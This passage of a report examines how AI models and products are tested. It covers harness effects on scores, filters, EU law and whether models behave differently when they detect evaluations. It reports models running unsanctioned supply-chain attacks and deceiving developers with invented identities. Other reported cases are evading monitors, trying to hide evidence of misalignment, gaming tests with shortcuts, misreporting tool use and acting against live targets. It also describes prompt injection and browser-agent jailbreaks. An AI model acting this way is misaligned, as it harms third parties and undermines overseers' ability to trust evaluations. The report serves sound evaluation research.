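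Within the FAA, too, only some staff knew about the change. A government report quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* found that flight-test staff knew MCAS had changed, while key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. The official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes. Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established process, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The process required Boeing to reassess what it had changed and the areas affected, but JATR noted that it did not require Boeing to analyze every interaction across the whole aircraft.

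Boeing later made MCAS compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle became too steep, and stop while the pilots still had enough control. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the integrated safety analysis, they also found a very rare computer failure that nobody had blamed for either crash. This failure also required the pilots to react quickly.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

A developer could easily repeat Boeing's mistake about pilots with an AI agent. Suppose the developer lets an agent make payments because a person has to approve each one, and assumes that person will catch the bad ones. Testers show volunteers a single fraudulent payment with no other alerts on the screen, and nearly all of them reject it. At work, the same people may have to review 200 payments a day while false alarms interrupt them. The test would support the developer's assumption only under conditions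 that rarely occur. If someone raises the agent's spending limit after the test, as Boeing extended MCAS after its failure study, the test no longer covers the system in use.

Other parts of the Boeing case apply less well to AI. Boeing's engineers could trace a signal from the sensor to the stabiliser and write a rule that removed the fault. Nobody can trace everything a language model does in that way, and retraining it to fix one behaviour may change others. An attacker can also look for the moment and the combination of weaknesses that do the most damage, whereas a sensor breaks regardless of how busy the pilots are. AI auditors therefore have to consider joint failures that an aircraft engineer could reasonably dismiss as too unlikely.

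A release audit also involves far less work. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours over more than 22 months on its review after the crashes. Three testers with five days each have about 120 hours, so a release audit can't include a whole-system analysis of that kind unless the developer has already done most of it.

### The case for reviewing parts

Testing only complete products would be slow. If a developer offers four models, five sets of tools and three filter settings, and each test takes a day, testing every part takes 12 days and testing every combination takes 60.

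Testing parts also makes faults easier to find. When a complete product gives a harmful answer, the tester doesn't know whether the model, the filter or the instructions caused it. A good result for the complete product can also hide a weak part. If a strong filter screens a model that never refuses anything, the product may pass every test, but the model will still answer harmful requests if someone steals it or gets around the filter.

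After the 737 MAX crashes, JATR still accepted that a manufacturer could spread its safety analyses over several documents, provided they were well organised and followed each function as a whole. Brundage and colleagues hope for something similar in AI, an "organizational safety and security case". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. Theirs would combine findings about a company's models, hardware and decision-making, but they say it still needs research.

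For such an argument to work, each team has to write down what it needs from the other parts, and somebody has to test whether those parts provide it. In the chatbot example, the model team would write that it relies on the filter to notice an attack spread over many questions. The filter team would write that it relies on monitoring, and the monitoring team would write that it relies on the filter. Anyone who compared the statements would see that the filter and monitoring teams were relying on each other. One rehearsal of the forty-question attack from an ordinary account would then test all three assumptions, probably in less than a day.

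A written list can't include interactions that nobody has thought of, so testers still need time to use the complete product without a script. The assumptions also have to reach the people who check them. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that Boeing left key assumptions about pilots' reactions out of the safety assessment it submitted to the FAA. And the tests have to include whatever else is likely to be happening at the time. If a chatbot's safety depends on staff who investigate flagged accounts, the rehearsal should be unannounced, on an ordinary working day when they already have a queue of false alarms.

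## How does testing a product differ from testing the model inside it?

A rehearsed attack from an ordinary account tests a chatbot as customers get it, but many published results come from testing the model without some of the product's safeguards. For its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that guard the public service, and its deception tests without the standing instructions its own apps use to prevent deception. It did switch on its protections for teenagers when it tested them. Each choice is reasonable, but a reader who takes every score in the card as a score for ChatGPT will misread many of them.

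### What each layer does to the risk

Suppose a pharmacy chain rents a model from a developer and uses it to build an assistant that customers can ask about medicines and use to reorder prescriptions. Several layers lie between the model and the customer, and each can make the assistant safer or more dangerous than the model alone.

The model receives hidden instructions before every conversation. An instruction to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services lowers the risk, but one to keep answers short and cheerful could make the model leave out a warning about mixing two drugs.

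Tools let the model act. If it can look up a customer's prescriptions, it may catch a dangerous combination the customer forgot to mention, but if it can also place orders, a mistake can send someone the wrong medicine.

**Retrieval** finds documents and adds them to the model's input. These documents can correct what the model learned in training, or introduce errors if they are out of date. Retrieval also exposes the model to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A model that only answers typed questions doesn't face this kind of attack. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tried 1,810 such attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards. According to OpenAI, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6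 Sol.

Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. Remembering an allergy makes an assistant safer, but if it stores a customer's mistaken belief about a dose, it may repeat the mistake for months.

**Routing** sends each request to one of several models, usually to save money. The chain may have tested its best model while a cheaper one answers the questions that look simple. A developer can also vary a single model's behaviour by account. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester with a trusted account would therefore miss refusals that a flagged user might get for the same request.

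Filters can stop an attacker, but they may also block a frank question from someone who has just taken an overdose. Monitoring can let staff step in when a conversation goes wrong. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour. But when OpenAI told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes succeeded.

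The interface affects what users notice. It might show an emergency number in a red box, or lay out a guess so neatly that it looks like a prescription. Users also choose the questions, leave out details and decide whether to follow the advice.

### Why a model's score sets no limit on the product's risk

The same model can produce different error rates in different products. Suppose the pharmacy's model, tested alone, gives a wrong dose in 2% of its answers. If the chain adds a check that catches nine in ten wrong doses, customers will see an error in 0.2% of answers. The chain could instead add a library of leaflets in which 5% of the entries give an outdated dose. If the model repeats those entries and otherwise makes mistakes as before, it will be wrong in about 6.9% of answers (5% from the leaflets, plus 2% of the other 95%).

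Testing the model alone gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the product's risk without further evidence. For an upper bound, testers would have to show that the model had at least the tools, information and harness it will have in the product, that the test cases were at least as hard as real ones, and that no other part of the product can increase harm. For a lower bound, they would have to show that nothing in the product prevents the failures they saw.

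Testing a model without its safeguards can give an upper bound on what an attacker could do with it, if the testers' harness and skill match the attacker's. The test is less reliable for accidents, because a safeguard that stops attackers can also hinder honest users, as when a filter blocks a question about an overdose.

### Astra's score with two harnesses

Even a test of "the model alone" needs some harness, and the choice of harness can greatly change the result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one of the clearest comparisons. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them.

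ARC Prize ran the same model with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
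|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

These games are harmless, but someone measuring a model's hacking skills also has to choose a harness. If a developer's policy required extra safeguards above a score of 70%, the model would fall below the threshold with one harness and far above it with the other. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model performs with its developer's own features. A safety auditor usually needs at least the second measurement, because customers and attackers will use whatever works best.

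People also quote scores without naming the harness that produced them. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the harness's effect on Sol's scores in July.

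### From refusing in chat to acting in a browser

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues tested models on harmful requests, both in ordinary chat and as agents controlling a web browser. The agents often did things that the same models had refused to help with in chat. Those models are now long out of date.

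Developers have since started testing what agents do as well as what they write. For Astra, OpenAI built tests in realistic workplace software, such as email, web browsing and sales applications. The tests included ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, instructions that tell the model when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

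| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | Misaligned outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Written instructions alone prevented more than half of Sol's bad outcomes and cut its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Testing Sol without those instructions would have overstated the product's risk on these tasks by a factor of more than two.

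The policy made much less difference to Astra, which had fewer bad outcomes to prevent. Its rate of leaking data was about the same with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). A developer therefore can't assume that a layer will protect a new model as much as it protected the last one. How the models compare also depends on the set-up, since Astra's rate was less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy but more than a third with it.

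This is a newer version of Kumar's question, but OpenAI's figures compare agents with other agents, not chat with browser as Kumar did. They therefore can't show whether the gap between the two has closed.

### What happened when the public used medical chatbots

The largest gap between a model and its use may come from the users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses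 from each of the four groups.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants then listed one in their final answers in less than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group, which had no chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

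Participants often didn't tell the model enough, and they often didn't pick out the right suggestion from its replies. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to choose among mostly wrong suggestions. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

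Tests without human participants didn't predict these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

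OpenAI uses simulated users to test Astra on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These simulations are deliberately difficult and measure whether the model's replies break OpenAI's policies, which is narrower than measuring whether a person makes a better decision. The simulations can find bad replies, but Bean's results suggest they can't replace a trial with people.

The study's percentages shouldn't be applied to current products, because the models are old and the participants were only imagining an illness. The models working alone also had an advantage, because they received the whole scenario in a doctor's words. But real patients won't supply a doctor's summary either, so a medical chatbot has to work without one.

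### Britain's test of Astra with the filters off

In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that is easy to mistake for a test of the released product. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* describes how AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges inside a simulation. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants harmful code in software that other programs rely on. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would try to solve the challenges by attacking simulated open-source projects outside its assignment.

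According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a complete supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra took unsanctioned actions less often, but still did so in 4 of 49 runs from a subset of the scenarios. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 20%.

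AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. The test shows that training alone didn't reliably stop the model, so the product depends on its other safeguards for tasks like these. It doesn't show how often the released product would complete an attack. If the classifiers stopped 99% of the attacks, the rate on these tasks would be about 0.3%, and if they stopped half, it would be about 15%. Only a test with the classifiers on could show which is closer. Even that rate wouldn't describe ordinary use, because most customers don't give the product difficult hacking tasks.

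The 29.2% isn't an upper bound either. AISI called Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation, and the lack of a human user may also have affected the result. Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. An attentive user might have refused permission, but users who leave an agent running overnight may not be available to answer.

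OpenAI's own test had made Astra look much better behaved than Sol, whereas AISI's made it look worse. OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in the software around the test. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Neither test of Astra had the cyber safeguards on, so the reversal must come from some other difference, such as the scenarios or the instructions. OpenAI cautioned that Astra's zero rate covered only two planted services. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results are informative outside the specific settings tested.

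Testing with the filters off can also be dangerous. In another hacking evaluation, AISI ran a single challenge 122 times and found that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. OpenAI said AISI had allowed internet access partly so that the agents would work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. Cutting off internet access is safer but makes the test less realistic.

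### Four ways to set up a test

| Set-up | What it can certify | What it misses | Cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with safeguards removed | What testers could get from the model, as an estimate of what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed | Whether the safeguards would fail, and what happens in normal use | Often cheap per run, but needs secure isolation and skilled elicitation | The developer, outsiders it admits, or anyone if the weights are public |
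| Model as trained | How the model responds to the test tasks, including what it refuses | The product's instructions, tools, filters and monitoring | Usually lowest, because much of it can be automated | Anyone with access to the model, which before release requires the developer's permission |
| Full product | Whether the layers work together on the tested tasks in that configuration | Other configurations, and what people do with the answers | Higher, because testers need realistic accounts and tools, and sometimes the company's staff | The company that runs the product, or outsiders with accounts and legal permission |
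| Product with real users | How the people studied fared on particular tasks | Rare harms, determined attackers and other groups of users | Highest, often months of work with hundreds of people | A company with users, or researchers with participants and ethical approval |

Trials with real users take much longer than a typical testing window. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared structured assistants with a minimally instructed chatbot on how well they prepared patients for a medical appointment. The study ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. A developer couldn't fit a trial like this into the week before a launch, but could run one on an earlier product and use the results to design better tests.

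Developers can partly test how a model will behave in a product by replaying real tasks. OpenAI simulated an internal deployment of Astra using more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding agent. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than Sol. The tasks were realistic but came from OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI said the results did not directly measure safety for outside customers.

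Testing more of the product also makes the results noisier. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents introduces "a lot more sources of variance". A simple calculation shows how expensive this can be. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ points, the number of runs needed to estimate its average to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, is

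n = (1.96 × σ / 2)²

If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a tester needs about 96 runs to estimate its average score to within 2 points with 95% confidence. Suppose that in the product, retrieval and routing each independently add a standard deviation of 10 points, and differences between users add 20. Variances add, so the total is 10² + 10² + 10² + 20² = 700, seven times the variance of the model alone. The tester now needs about 670 runs for the same precision, and each one probably costs more.

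This is a good reason to test models first, but it doesn't make a model's score a better estimate of the product's risk. In the pharmacy example, testers could measure the model's 2% error rate very precisely and still greatly underestimate the 6.9% rate that customers would experience, so a rough test of the complete assistant would be more useful.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that safety depends so much on context that nobody can settle it by examining a model. One of their examples is a phishing email. The model may receive only a request for a persuasive message, which could equally be meant for honest marketing. The harm depends on who sends the message and where its link leads. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should mostly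 lie outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

The argument is convincing for tasks like this, where the same output can be harmless or harmful. A model that refused to write any persuasive email would be useless to honest customers who want one, and would hardly slow down criminals who can write their own. But there are three reasons to test models anyway.

Some models have no fixed product around them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's safeguards, as a thief could with stolen weights, and can also retrain it to stop refusing. For an open-weight model, a test with the safeguards removed is therefore close to a test of what the developer released. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven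 months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm even if the developer never puts it in a public product.

One model may also be part of thousands of products. The pharmacy chain has no virologists, and it would be wasteful for every company that rents the model to test whether it can help someone make a pathogen. The developer can test for that once. If the developer fixes a problem in the model itself, every product that uses the new version can benefit.

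The third reason is that model tests can give people warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network called Zero Energy. The older model succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the newer one in all 12 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

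AISI had disabled the safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use ChatGPT to break into a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That advice was sensible, because OpenAI's filters don't protect anyone from a similar model that someone else releases without them. It is uncertain when such a model might arrive, and AISI warned that its measurements of the gap between open and closed models don't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

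Narayanan and Kapoor accepted some of this. They wanted red-teaming of models to serve mainly as an early warning of what adversaries could do, and Zero Energy is a good example. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "safe". A model test may be enough to establish safety if the model falls far short of a dangerous ability, but if the model has that ability, somebody also has to test the product.

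### Who must test what under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, and it sets different rules for models and systems.

The developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the developer also has to evaluate it, including with adversarial testing, and reduce those risks. Under the code of practice, developers should test the model with tools and harnesses like those they expect people to use, so even model-level testing takes some account of products. According to NPR, the Act recommends but doesn't require that large developers use outside evaluators.

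The rules for systems depend mainly on what a system is for. Suppose a software company rents a model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, which the Act classes as a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will be responsible for the tool as its "provider". Before selling the tool, the company will have to test it against measures and thresholds that suit the tool's purpose, and show that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring tools can make this assessment themselves. The employer that uses the tool will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works.

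| Company | What it has to examine | What it probably can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's systemic risks, if it is in that class | How an employer will use it to rank applicants |
| Software company | The complete hiring tool, for its intended purpose | The model's training and its behaviour without safeguards |
| Employer | The tool's operation in its own workplace | Most of the technical detail behind a ranking |

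Each company depends on information from its supplier. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But a small software company may struggle to get a large developer to run a test for it, and the developer's general documentation may contain little about ranking applicants.

Building on a model doesn't usually make a company responsible for the model itself. European Commission guidelines from 2025 say that this changes if the company modifies the model substantially, and suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used for the original training. Adding hidden instructions, tools and a filter falls far below that threshold, but it can change the product's risk more than modest retraining.

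The Act treats an ordinary chatbot differently from the hiring tool. If the chatbot has no high-risk purpose, its provider mainly has to disclose that it is AI, and the Act doesn't require the high-risk tests on the finished product. For the most capable chatbots, the law may therefore require someone to test the model but not the product that contains it. An employer that adopts a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and have to test it, probably without knowing much about how the product works.

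## Does a test result still hold after release?

An employer who adopts a chatbot months after its launch has to decide whether the pre-release test results still apply. The version on sale may differ from the one the auditors tested, the company may have since changed the product around the model, and the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

### Testing one version and releasing another

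Evaluators often test a version of a model that customers never get. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and both Apollo and the UK institute began with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model".

If the tested version of a model was stronger than the released one and couldn't do something dangerous, the released version probably can't either. If the tested version was weaker, a finding about ability needs a margin for error. Findings about behaviour don't carry over in the same way, because the last weeks of training could make a model more or less deceptive, and only a test of the later version would show which.

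An auditor could check that the released model is the one tested by using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one digit of the file produces a completely different code. The developer would give the auditor a hash of the model's weights when testing begins and another at release, and matching hashes would mean the weights were the same. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer hashed the file its servers were running, unless someone independent watched the hashing. A mismatch isn't always cause for alarm, because developers may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file but may hardly change the model's behaviour.

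An auditor who can only send requests could compare answers instead. Suppose the tested checkpoint answers "yes" to a borderline question half the time. The auditor asks it 400 times, then asks the released version 400 times with the same settings. If they are the same model, the two shares of "yes" will differ by more than about 7 percentage points only once in twenty comparisons:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.07

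A gap of 15 points would be good evidence that something had changed. A small gap would be weak evidence that nothing had, because retraining on one narrow subject can leave other answers as they were. The auditor would therefore need many questions, including some on the subjects of the audit. The auditor should also send them from an ordinary account that the company can't identify. Otherwise the company could direct the auditor's requests to the version that passed.

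### Volkswagen's cars and language models

Even if the auditor tests exactly the version that is released, the system may behave differently during the test than it does in use. In the best-known case of this, the American environmental regulator accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software tracked steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving.

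Volkswagen designed its software to detect emissions tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. Language models seem to learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there is no single line of code that an investigator could find and remove. Volkswagen's cars always emitted less when they detected a test, but a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better. In both cases, someone has to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use to catch the problem.

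### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that people still did better than the best model.

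Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

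Scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the examples of real use. All the models in Li's study rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by others. Asking a model whether a conversation looks like real use also measures only what it can recognise when asked, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted.

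Researchers can ask a model to classify a run as a test or a real conversation, or they can search its written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When asked, the model classified at least 98.9% of runs from every kind of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Without being asked, it mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

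A model's remarks about being tested give only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without writing that down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, except in jailbreak tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as rarely during tests as in real use. It cautions that the rarity of these remarks is not evidence that Beam was unaware of being tested.

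Researchers with white-box access can look for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network, to separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes scored above 0.7 in all six models examined. For its own models, Anthropic also has a judge model score whether the internal signs of awareness are connected to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the latest figures from Anthropic's system card. The judge found such a connection in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the card gives little information about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse,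 or by how much.

### When awareness distorts a result

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 10% of the rest. It classifies 80% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests.

Rate in tests = 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

Rate in real use = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

The test would understate the real rate of misbehaviour by a factor of more than three. But if the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it identified a situation as a test, the result would be accurate even if it identified every test. An auditor therefore can't use a figure like Anthropic's 43% to work out how far to correct a result. That requires an experiment that changes whether the model identifies a situation as a test and checks whether its behaviour changes too.

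Evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being observed is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models noticeably changed how often they complied with requests depending on whether they thought they were being observed. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested and reported modest increases in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

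In one small experiment, a newer model responded much more strongly than an older one to being told that a task was part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used one task, and peralice called the work very tentative.

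Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

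The models often misjudged the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious hidden instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so the exact size of the gap in results between them is uncertain.

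### When a model knows who is asking

Some models can also recognise the person using them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, puts a logged-in user's account email address into the model's input. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, examines what models do with such information. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented colleagues of theirs, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks didn't depend on who was asking.

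The average effects were small, but some individuals had much larger ones. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. Refusal rates for the famous group as a whole hardly changed, so an average would have hidden these differences.

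In a smaller comparison, Askell's name lowered the confidence of 22 of 24 models from six families. Most of the latest models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, although their behaviour still shifted, so an auditor reading the reasoning would probably miss the effect. Zhong and colleagues didn't study auditors' accounts, but an invented colleague with the right employer still caused shifts, though weaker ones. It would be sensible to run part of any audit under ordinary names and compare the results with those from the auditor's own account.

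### What METR could not settle about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is unclear whether any of its three time-horizon estimates applies to real use. The estimates were 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Such a run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success assumes that customers' tasks offer similar shortcuts and that taking them gets the work done.

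METR added that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have got a different rate from the same checkpoint. METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. OpenAI had shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

Testing the same checkpoint for longer wouldn't show whether a model that behaves better has improved or has only learned to evade the monitors. METR called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm".

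### Testing on real conversations

Testing a model on what people really ask is like measuring a car's emissions on the road, and a developer can partly do it before release. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how common these would be after release, then checked the forecast against real use. Because the conversations were real, the model showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

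The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between two models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4 overall, it was no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The method's largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the live product.

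Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Even this kind of test may stop working as models improve. OpenAI warned in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that a new generation of models may recognise a setting as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

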